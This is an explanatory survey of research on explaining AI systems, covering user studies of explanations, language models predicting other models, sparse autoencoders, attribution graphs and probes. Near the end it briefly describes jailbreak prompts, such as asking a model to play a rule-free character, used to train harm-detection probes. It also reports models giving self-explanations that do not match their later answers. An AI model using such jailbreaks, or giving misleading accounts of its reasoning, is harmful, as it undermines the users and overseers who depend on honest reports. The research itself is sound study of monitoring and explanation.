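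Before each move, the agent builds a tree of possible futures. It picks its 20 most promising moves and the opponent's 10 most promising replies, and a neural network predicts the state of the game after each combination. It then looks one more step ahead in the same way, with fewer moves, and another network estimates the chance of winning from each state it reaches. The agent assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the agent. If the replies to move A would leave it with a 90% or 40% chance of winning, and the replies to move B with a 70% or 60% chance, it chooses B.

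This tree is an internal representation that people can read, because its branches are moves and game states. It captures all the reasons for a decision, but it is too large to show in full.

To test the hypothesis, the team gave 11 people explanations with the tree and another 11 explanations without a model of the future. The team then counted the statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on an explanation. People with the tree made 48 such statements and the others made 20. Ten of the 11 people with the tree made at least one, compared with five of the 11 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in sixteen.

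The result fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it. The tree contained more information, so people had more to talk about. A count of statements also doesn't show whether people had coherent mental models or could predict the agent's moves any better.

### After-action review

The team noticed that people using these explanations had to work out how to study the agent while also trying to understand it. The team gave them a method by adapting the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s for discussing soldiers' decisions. In the adapted version, a facilitator first explains the game and the agent's goal. For each decision, the reviewer says what should happen, watches what does happen, explains why it happened and draws a lesson. At the end, the reviewer draws general lessons from all the decisions.

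Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested the method on 65 people who had played strategy games but had never studied AI. Everyone saw the same trees for two decisions, and the trees contained ten known flaws. One flaw was a prediction that two troops of a certain type would appear, although the only building that produced them could make just one per round. Another was that the agent estimated its chance of winning at 0.1% after one move and more than 99% after an almost identical one.

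| | With review (33 people) | Without review (32 people) | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 | |
| Share of the ten flaws found (recall) | 23.3% | 8.0% | 1.12 |
| Share of reports that were real flaws (precision) | 17.9% | 11.6% | 0.51 |

Recall and precision were both higher with the review, whereas people who report more problems usually find more of the real flaws but also raise more false alarms. People using the review found about 2.3 of the ten flaws on average, compared with 0.8 for the others. Khanna and colleagues write that people using it were almost six times as likely to find any particular flaw, but this figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference. The precision figures are slightly too low because someone who reported the same flaw twice got credit for it only once.

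The agent had produced all these flaws itself, but the researchers exaggerated some of them after people in early trials rarely noticed them. They also showed only five of the 20 moves in each tree, chosen so that every flaw was visible. People would probably find fewer flaws in a full tree where none were exaggerated. The review group spent significantly longer on the task, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra time.

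The study tested whether people could detect errors in predictions the agent had already made. Detecting these errors is a useful step towards predicting the agent's failures, since someone who knows that it miscounts troops can expect bad decisions when the count matters. But Khanna and colleagues didn't ask participants to predict which later games the agent would lose.

### Predicting planted failures

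The final study of CAMEL, the system from Charles River Analytics, came closer to this. In another game based on StarCraft II, people could play alone or hand part of the job to an AI helper. According to Druce and colleagues, the researchers deliberately made the helper fail in about a third of the rounds. Under one of the rules they planted, it moved towards the enemy without attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

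People first played alone, then with the helper, and then with the helper again after studying CAMEL's explanations of the helper's past actions. After the explanations, they were better at judging when the helper would do well or badly, and they scored higher. Some understood the kind of situation in which the helper failed well enough to prevent it, luring enemies out of the bottom left so that the planted rule wouldn't apply. Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement without explanations, which suggests that practice alone didn't account for the gains.

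The researchers had to work hard to get this result. In an earlier version, the game and the helper were too complicated for anyone without a background in AI to learn enough about them in the hour available. Participants also firmly expected the helper to behave sensibly, because designers of commercial games make computer players do so almost all the time. Some refused to use the helper after seeing a few failures. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because a human would never fail in that way. Many described the helper as if it were a person, for example as "scared of the big enemies".

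To overcome this, the researchers guided people through the explanations, had them read each one aloud and say what it meant, and showed them contrasting examples of good and bad play. The study therefore tested explanations and teaching together. The planted failures also followed short, exact rules, which are much easier to explain than the failures of an agent that has memorised thousands of situations.

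### Explanation as learning

By the end of their studies, Dodge and colleagues came to see explainable AI as a form of education. Users need a way to work through explanations, just as students need a course of study as well as a textbook. Tests should match what the user is supposed to learn. In the tank game, the two explanations together helped people describe the agent but not predict its behaviour, so a researcher who had collected only the descriptions would have considered the explanations a success.

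Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller, of the programme's psychology team, took a similar view in a 2020 paper. They described explaining AI as "an exploratory process" and based their model of it on abduction, reasoning from a puzzling observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. For example, someone who sees the tank ignore a weak enemy might guess that it is protecting a friendly fort, then watch for a situation that would prove the guess wrong. A year later, Clancey and Hoffman drew lessons for explainable AI research from tutoring programs such as GUIDON, which Clancey had built.

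This view fits the study of questions about pictures, where people learned more from making predictions and seeing the results than from looking at explanations. If people learn by experimenting with a system, the value of readable internals is also harder to measure, because a study has to separate what they learned through explanations from what they would have learned by watching the system's behaviour.

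### How far the programme met its aim

DARPA's 2017 slides listed questions that users should be able to answer about an AI system, including "When do you succeed?" and "When do you fail?" The CAMEL study is the best evidence that explanations can help users answer these questions. But its explanations didn't draw on the helper's internal representations, so the result doesn't show that reading such representations helps people predict failures.

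The evidence for explanations based on internals is weaker. Heat maps didn't help people predict a model's answers in the larger study, and in the smaller one they clearly improved people's understanding of only one of two models. The search tree helped people find flaws when they had a structured method, but they still missed most of the flaws. None of these studies tested sentences built from labelled neurons, like those in EQUAS.

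Researchers gave much less attention to predictions about unfamiliar situations, although DARPA had started from the problem of missions that nobody had planned. Participants made predictions about the same game, or the same sort of pictures, that they had just studied. Chandrasekaran and colleagues came closest to testing unfamiliar situations. When people had to predict the model's exact answer, most of the photographs were unrelated to the question, so they might have to predict what colour the model would give for an umbrella that wasn't there. But they had already practised on similar mismatches. The Amidar agent did play on altered boards, but the researchers made the prediction themselves.

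None of these studies tested whether people could predict the effects of further training. DARPA did not include this in its measures of a user's mental model. If someone had retrained the helper, a user who had learned to avoid its planted failures would have had to start again.

Oregon State's work continued after the programme ended. Koujalgi and colleagues reused the team's software and some of its review questions in a study where 86 people predicted an agent's moves in a version of noughts and crosses with 36 squares and a goal of four in a row. The agent's network scored every square, and three kinds of chart displayed the scores. Each of eight groups saw a different combination of the charts, from none to all three.

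Each of the 86 people made four predictions. Only 10, 3 and 3 of them chose the right square on the first three, but 80 did on the fourth, because that move won the game. With partial credit, the groups differed significantly only on the first prediction, where people who saw one particular pair of charts did worse than the others. On average, they chose a square that the agent ranked about 15 places below its actual move, compared with about 11 places for people who saw no charts. The researchers made several such comparisons, so this difference may be due to chance.

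## Experiments in which people or models predict another model's answers

Few of the DARPA programme's studies could distinguish between what people learned from an explanation and what they learned by watching the system. Hase and Bansal designed their 2020 experiment to isolate the explanation's effect. Later researchers ran similar tests on a larger scale, often with a language model making the predictions instead of a person.

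### LIME, prototypes and three other methods

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the answers of two neural networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's answers and predicted its answers on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the network's answer, and predicted its answer to an altered version of the input, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. Each student's first round was the baseline for the second. Going over the examples twice probably helped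 little by itself, since most explanation methods produced no clear gain.

LIME, one of the five methods, explains a single answer by fitting a weighted sum to the network's outputs for altered copies of the input. Hase and Bansal limited the sum to five words or facts. The network rated the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights, which added up to 1.04 with the constant, and gave "sucks" a weight of −0.23. Students then had to predict the network's answer for "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". This version keeps the two positive words, and "bothers" is much like "sucks", so a reader of LIME's weights would expect the answer to stay positive, and it did.

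LIME uses only the network's inputs and outputs, whereas the prototype method draws on internal representations. A prototype model turns an input into a vector z and compares it with stored vectors, each of which represents an example. Its measure of similarity to a stored vector p is

similarity = exp(−‖z − p‖²),

where ‖z − p‖ is the distance between the two. A squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 0.90, and a squared distance of 2 gives 0.14. The model gives the answer that belongs to the most similar example, and shows that example to the user as its explanation.

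Anchor, the third method, looks for a short rule, such as the presence of a particular word, under which the network nearly always gives the same answer. The "decision boundary" method shows a series of small edits that eventually changes the network's answer. The composite method combines the other four. The table gives the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Film reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
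|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |

The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data. Only LIME's gain on the income data and the prototypes' gain in the counterfactual test were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so both findings need repeating. Prototypes may have failed in the forward test because students couldn't look back at the examples while predicting, and some said they had trouble remembering them.

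LIME can understate how much a review's words matter to the network. In one case, the network rated as positive a review that called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". LIME gave every word a weight below 0.04 and put nearly all of the score, 0.91, into the constant term, which suggested that the words hardly mattered. Yet changing three of the five words in LIME's explanation made the network's answer negative.

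The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the network had given its answer. LIME and the composite method got the highest ratings, though the composite did not clearly improve the students' predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction, so there was no sign that students could tell which explanations would help them.

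### Seeing inside a pricing model

LIME's weighted sum only approximates a network. If the model is itself a weighted sum, people can see its weights directly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants to test how seeing the weights affects people.

Participants estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with a model's help. Some had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Some also saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only its price. With one exception, the researchers chose flats for which both models gave the same rounded price, so that any difference in people's behaviour would come from how the model was presented.

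In the first experiment, people guessed the model's price for each of 12 flats, saw the actual output and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed its prices best. Their advantage, calculated from the test statistic, was about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. But people who saw all eight weights guessed worst, behind even those who saw no weights. Seeing the weights helped people predict the model's output when there was little arithmetic to do, but seems to have hindered them when there was more.

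The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price was far too high because the model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and didn't account for there being only one bedroom. People who could see the weights corrected the price less than people who couldn't, even though the weights could have helped them spot the error. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, which used prices closer to the US average. Seeing the weights hurt people's corrections much less than it helped them predict the two-input model.

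Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. The screen full of numbers might have distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. People who had just predicted the model's price accurately might have started from that number when making their own estimate. Those who couldn't see the weights often assumed that the model would allow for the missing bedrooms, so they guessed too low when predicting its price, which gave them a better starting point.

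In the third experiment, people priced every flat themselves before they saw the model, and the harmful effect of seeing the weights disappeared. In the fourth, nobody had to guess the model's price, so people could not start from that guess. Half the participants saw a red warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the price less when there was no warning, by about 0.35 standard deviations, but there was no significant difference when there was one. This fits the idea that the numbers distracted people but doesn't prove it, because a warning that tells everyone what to look for could close the gap whatever caused it.

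The researchers had used the weights to predict the model's failures. They saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the unusual flats with this in mind. The weights therefore helped experts who were looking for a weakness in advance, but not participants who were pricing a series of flats.

Few researchers run such tests. In 2025, Ashley Suh and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 128 of them, or 0.7%, reported any kind of study with people.

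### A language model as the observer

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to predict how two smaller language models would answer yes-or-no questions. The models had 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the questions covered 12 topics such as hiring, moral dilemmas and flattery. The questions had no objectively right answers, so GPT-4 couldn't do well just by knowing the subject.

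They made the questions from templates with five gaps, and filled some gaps in the test questions with phrases that were missing from the observer's examples. GPT-4 therefore had to apply what it learned to slightly unfamiliar cases. For each test question, it saw ten similar questions with the model's probability of answering yes, either with or without an explanation of each answer. If the model's probability of a yes is p and the observer's prediction is q, the error is

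p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

A perfect prediction scores 0. Predicting 60% when the true figure is 80% scores 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. The average errors were close to 0.09 whatever explanation GPT-4 received.

| Explanation | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The model's own reasons | 0.10 | 0.10 |
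| Attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The last two methods use the model's internals. Attention weights show how strongly the model draws on each piece of the text as it processes the rest. Integrated Gradients measures how sensitive the output is to each piece as the input changes gradually from a blank to the real text. But the researchers reduced the results of both methods to lists of the 25 most important pieces of text. These lists showed GPT-4 which pieces had mattered but not what the model had done with them, so this was a weak test of what internals can reveal.

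GPT-4 might also have failed to use good explanations. To check, Mills and colleagues had it predict the answers of an artificial model that followed a simple formula, using true explanations. A rough description of the formula reduced GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. They also paid ten people to work 40 hours each on a sample of the original questions. Explanations made no clear difference to them overall either, though a few kinds helped with hiring questions. GPT-4 predicted better than they did on almost every topic.

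### Models that explain themselves

A language model can also write its own explanation, but this is part of its output and may not reflect the computation that produced its answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures for such explanations. Generality measures how far an explanation applies beyond the original question, and precision measures how often predictions based on it are correct. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can. An observer would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation was general but imprecise.

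Chen and colleagues found that even GPT-4's explanations had low precision, and they found no link between how precise an explanation was and how plausible it seemed. Their observers always saw the explanation, so the study had no baseline for how well they could predict the model's answers without it.

Hong and Roth added that baseline in January 2026. They used yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Three language models answered the questions and either reasoned step by step beforehand or justified their answers afterwards. When other language models acted as observers, these explanations raised prediction accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker observer and 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted better without them.

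People gained much less from explanations. Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with explanations. With 700 predictions in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points even if we treat every prediction as independent, so this gain could easily be chance. But the explanations raised people's average confidence in their predictions from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5.

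The scoring may partly explain the difference between people and language models. The language models could decline to guess, and the weaker one scored only 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions without explanations, which is below chance. If a refusal counted as a wrong answer, some of the gain may have come from the model declining less often once it had an explanation. Hase and Bansal had avoided this problem by requiring a prediction every time. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so it was a poor substitute for them.

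People's accuracy also depended on how the researchers altered the questions. Without an explanation, people correctly predicted 82% of the answers when a word like "all" was replaced with "some", but only 36% when an assumption in the question was reversed. Judging by participants' comments, explanations seemed to help when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, and to help less when the new question changed a condition they had not mentioned.

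Mayne and colleagues found a more consistent benefit in a larger study of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made yes-or-no judgements about patients, employees and bank customers, and chose between two actions in moral dilemmas. Five other language models predicted each model's answer to a follow-up case, which for most tasks was another real record that differed from the first in one or two details. Explanations increased the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model explained, which is 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

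Even with the explanation, all five observers were wrong in 6% to 15% of cases. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although an observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would stay on course again.

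Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model's explanations reflect knowledge of itself that other models lack. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. This reduced the share of the possible improvement achieved from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. Across the five families, another model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The remaining benefit was small but consistent, and they take it as evidence that models have some access to their own reasons.

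A July 2026 position paper, *From Plausible to Actionable*, is more sceptical and argues that self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. It also notes that a model may answer the same question differently on different runs, which makes faithfulness harder to test. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always predicted the model's most likely answer would achieve 78% of the possible improvement, while the real observers achieved 36%, so most of the shortfall had another cause.

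### Why the studies disagree

In the January study, step-by-step reasoning was no more useful than a justification written after the answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a large difference between the two on another task. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini had to predict each model's exact answer to a different question about the same passage.

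| Explanation | Gain in exact matches (points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Justification after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential text, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Hong and Roth found the influential sentences and words by altering parts of the passage and seeing how the model's output changed. These "verbalised feature attributions" therefore rely only on the model's inputs and outputs, as LIME does. Rewording them more fluently didn't make them more useful, and a single word usually gave too little information.

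Step-by-step reasoning probably did so well because reasoning about a passage can cover facts that also answer other questions about it. In one example, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model's reasoning already included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, so the observer correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. To see how much of the benefit was specific to a model, Hong and Roth used the Llama model's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers. The average gain was 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own answers, so about three-quarters of the benefit came from information equally useful for predicting other models.

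Differences in design may also explain why Mills and colleagues found no benefit from self-explanations while Mayne and colleagues did. In Mills and colleagues' study, the predictor, GPT-4, had already seen ten of the model's answers to similar questions, which left less for an explanation to add. Mayne and colleagues' observers had seen only one answer, to a nearly identical case. Their results also varied by the kind of question. Explanations provided 43% of the possible improvement on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas, which most resemble the questions in ALMANACS, the benchmark Mills and colleagues used. The models Mayne and colleagues tested were also much more capable, although among the most advanced ones, larger models did not reliably give better explanations.

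### When the observer already knows the answer

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues identified a more basic problem with using language models as observers: the models can answer from their own knowledge without using the explanation.

Four language models tried to predict the answers of classifiers that sort texts into categories, such as biographies by profession, film reviews by sentiment and messages by emotion. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifiers were wrong in half the test cases, so a model that always predicted the correct category would score 50%.

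On several datasets, an observer scored above 70% when it knew only the task and the names of the categories. It had seen no explanations, and not even one example of the classifier's answers. To score 70%, it had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, since

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%.

A text that misleads one model presumably often misleads another in the same way. Balancing right and wrong answers is therefore not enough when the observer tends to make the same mistakes as the model it is predicting.

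Adding explanations made little difference. Three of the four observers predicted slightly better with them, and the fourth predicted worse. The content of an explanation often didn't seem to matter. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the classifier's concept for "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", a dental degree, while another used "scholarship" and "professor". The observer's average score was 71.2% with both. Explicitly telling the observers to imitate the classifier generally made their predictions worse.

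These concept explanations came from the classifiers' activations. The better description of "dentist" came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features. Poché and colleagues also tested explanations written by a language model and LIME, which uses only inputs and outputs. If an observer relies on its own knowledge, all of these could look equally useful, even if people would learn much more from the ones based on internal representations.

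The observers may still have used the explanations, which helped more when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, and the observer's own knowledge was less useful. The observers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so larger models might behave differently.

One remedy is to replace the category names with labels such as "Class_1", as Poché and other colleagues did in an earlier test, ConSim (2025), to make observers rely on the explanations. But an explanation can reveal which name belongs to which label. To demonstrate this, the researchers invented an explanation that only linked each label to its real name, so that "Class_0" came with the concept "surgeon". It outperformed every genuine concept method, though it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

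This most directly weakens ConSim's rankings of explanation methods, since a method could score well by revealing the names. It also makes the scores in Chen and colleagues' study harder to interpret, because without a baseline nobody can tell how many correct predictions came from the observer's own knowledge. The study's finding of low precision is less affected, since such knowledge would usually raise the score.

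In ALMANACS, GPT-4 may have overlooked useful explanations. Mills and colleagues had some protection against this because their questions had no right answers, GPT-4 used the explanations of the artificial model well, and people got no clear overall benefit from the explanations either. GPT-4 could still have missed subtler information, so the result is weaker evidence against the explanations than it first appeared.

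Mayne et al. and Hong and Roth compared the same observer with and without explanations, so the observer's prior knowledge can't account for the gains in prediction. That knowledge could even have hidden part of the benefit by raising the baseline. But an explanation can also teach the observer about the task, and the tests with other models' explanations suggest that much of the gain came from this. Only a small part of the gain can count as evidence of insight into a particular model.

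Poché and colleagues recommend using more cases in which the model is wrong. If the model is wrong in 80% of cases, an observer that always gives the correct answer will score only 20%. They advise researchers who hide the category names to include an explanation that reveals the names, to see whether genuine methods can beat it. They also recommend using several observers, repeating the test enough times to get stable results, and choosing tasks that are new or difficult for the observers.

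The other studies suggest that researchers can also give the observer explanations from a different model, to measure how much of the benefit is specific to the model being predicted. They can use an artificial model with a known rule to test whether the observer uses good explanations at all. Researchers should also give some of the cases to people, since in Hong and Roth's study, language models gained far more from explanations than human participants did.

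## Taking language models apart into readable components

Most of the explanations in these experiments dealt with one answer at a time. Since about 2020, some researchers have tried to describe a whole network in readable components, so that anyone could work out its behaviour from them, as a patient reader could with MYCIN's rules. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern effort to the 2020 "Circuits" programme, which described neural networks as meaningful features connected by understandable algorithms. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic compared the work to turning a compiled program back into source code. They hoped it might even help people anticipate the safety problems of "powerful future models that have not yet been built" (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*).

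A component can have an accurate label and still be of little use for prediction. The label is accurate if it describes the inputs that have activated the component so far. To predict behaviour, people also need to know how the component affects the rest of the model and whether that effect will be the same on untested inputs.

### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

Neurons are the obvious components to start with, and in image networks many of them respond to something people can name. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, in Google's image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) scored the neurons of a small language model from 0 to 14. The median score was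 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron did. An OpenAI project that year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started that project, recalls both results in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026).

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A feature in this sense is a direction in the activations that stands for one thing. For example, a layer with two neurons can keep track of three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

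French = (1, 0), cooking = (−0.5, 0.87), football = (−0.5, −0.87).

When an English text expresses the cooking feature at a strength of 4, the two neurons have activations of −2 and 3.48. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in the feature's direction and adding the results. This gives about 4 for cooking and about −2 for each of the other two features. A function that turns negative numbers into zero then removes the two incorrect values.

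Superposition fails when several features are active together. If the text is about both cooking and football, each at a strength of 4, the activations are −4 and 0, and both features read as 2. If the text is also in French, at the same strength, the three directions cancel out and both activations are 0. Superposition therefore works only if each feature is rarely active, which is plausible for language, since most texts are about neither cooking nor football. Features also interfere much less in large layers. With 4,000 neurons, two directions chosen at random typically overlap by less than 2%.

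In this example, the second neuron has a large positive activation for cooking and a large negative one for football. Someone who looked only at its highest activations would label it "cooking", and every example they saw would fit. But they could not predict from that label that the activation would become strongly negative when the subject changed to football, or how this would affect everything that depends on the neuron.

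### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, researchers have to find their directions before they can read them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations with a few features from a large list. It has two parts. The encoder takes the activation vector x and gives each feature i a strength,

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where wᵢ and bᵢ are weights and a constant that it learns. The decoder has a direction dᵢ for each feature and adds them up, weighted by strength, to rebuild the activations as x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ, usually with a constant added. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

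loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. The other term is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight.

The cooking text, whose activations were −2 and 3.48, shows why the penalty matters. An autoencoder with a "cooking" direction can rebuild them exactly with one feature at a strength of 4. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. An autoencoder whose directions ran along the neurons would also rebuild them exactly, but it would need two features with strengths of 2 and 3.48, for a loss of about 0.55. Training therefore favours the cooking direction, although nothing in the training identifies the text as being about cooking. The penalty also means that this kind of autoencoder tends to set feature strengths too low, because reducing the strength from 4 to 3.95 adds 0.0025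 to the reconstruction error but takes 0.005 off the penalty. Later designs use other penalties.

To label a feature, a person or, more often, a language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and writes a description, much as researchers had done for neurons in image networks. Bricken and colleagues analysed a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and obtained more than 4,000 features, including some for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In May 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, with up to 34 million features. When engineers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. This technique, called steering, tests what a feature does as well as what activates it.

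The autoencoder's loss measures how well it rebuilds activations from a few features. It doesn't measure whether those are the features the language model uses, and there is no list of the model's true features to check them against. According to Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, weak activations often don't fit a feature's label, and some features don't activate on everything their label covers. A feature for words that begin with "s" may not activate on "snake" because a separate "snake" feature activates instead. The label correctly describes every word that activates the feature, but someone who relied on it would wrongly expect the feature to activate on "snake".

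### Tracing one answer through a model

A list of features doesn't explain how they combine to produce an answer. Sparse autoencoders make this hard to trace, because each feature is typically a mixture of a great many neurons, and each neuron applies its own function to its inputs. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) therefore uses transcoders. A transcoder learns to imitate a layer, computing the layer's output from its input using a few active features. Researchers can then trace the connections between features directly, without analysing individual neurons.

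In March 2025, Anthropic built on this idea with attribution graphs. Its researchers trained transcoders whose features could feed into all later layers, and substituted them for the model's neurons. For a given prompt, they recorded which features were active and added a correction wherever the substitute differed from the original. They also fixed the model's attention weights at their values on that prompt. With these held constant, each feature's effect on a later one is its activation multiplied by a weight. The graph shows the features as points and these effects as lines, and software removes the parts that barely affect the answer.

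For one of the prompts, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features that promote the name of a capital, activated features that promote "Austin". A weaker path led directly from Dallas to "Austin". The model had apparently worked out the state as an intermediate step, though it never wrote "Texas".

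If such a graph gives the "Austin" feature 5 points from Texas, 3 from "name a capital" and 1 from Dallas, for a total of 9, removing Texas should cut the total to 4. Researchers test such a prediction by changing the component in the original model, without the transcoders, and running the model again. When Anthropic's team suppressed the Texas features and put in California features recorded on a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

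That is much better evidence than a label, because the researchers predicted an output they hadn't yet seen, and the output would have been different if the Texas features had merely accompanied the answer. But they altered the model to get it. The graph describes one prompt, after the model has answered, so it is mainly an explanation. Using it to predict the answer for Oakland requires assuming that the model finds other capitals in the same way, which is reasonable for American cities but might not hold for a town the model has little information about.

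Anthropic's team got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and its published examples came from these successes. Even then, the graph left out parts of the mechanism. It can't show why the model attended to "Dallas", because the method holds the model's attention fixed. In a smaller test model, the best transcoder substitute produced the same next word as the original on only about half of the prompts when it ran without the corrections, so a reader who had only the features would often have predicted the wrong word.

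Transcoders may not be necessary for this kind of tracing. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a computation takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. They traced the same kind of question about cities, states and capitals through neurons, and could change the answer by steering those neurons.

### Google DeepMind's test of sparse features

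By 2024, many researchers were improving sparse autoencoders, and they usually measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations with a given number of features. To find out whether the features were useful for anything else, Smith and colleagues tried using them to detect when a user wants help with something harmful, a practical task, and published the results in March 2025.

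The standard tool for testing whether activations carry a given piece of information is a probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations. A dense probe, the ordinary kind, puts a weight on every activation in a layer. Smith and colleagues compared it with sparse probes, which could use only one or a few autoencoder features. They expected the sparse probes to perform better on out-of-distribution data. A dense probe can pick up any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless examples, such as their punctuation, whereas a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have to rely on the harm itself.

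The experiment used the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful ones included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to trick a model into complying, such as a request to play a character who has no rules. Other prompts looked harmful but only asked the model to count the words in a harmful request. A separate set of 3,850 prompts came from other sources and included jailbreaks that were missing from the training set, as well as new harmless tasks, such as repeating a harmful request in capital letters.

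| Probe | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One autoencoder feature | Failed to fit even the training set | Much worse than dense |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good | Clearly worse than dense |

The prediction about unfamiliar prompts was wrong. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained a dense probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations, and it did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe trained on the original activations. The autoencoder apparently discarded some of the information about harm.

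The features did help the team find faults in its own data. The harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, including whether they ended in brackets, and the team removed these differences before running the comparison. Removing them somewhat favoured the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned to look for brackets. However, the team thought it could probably have found the problem by simpler means, given more time.

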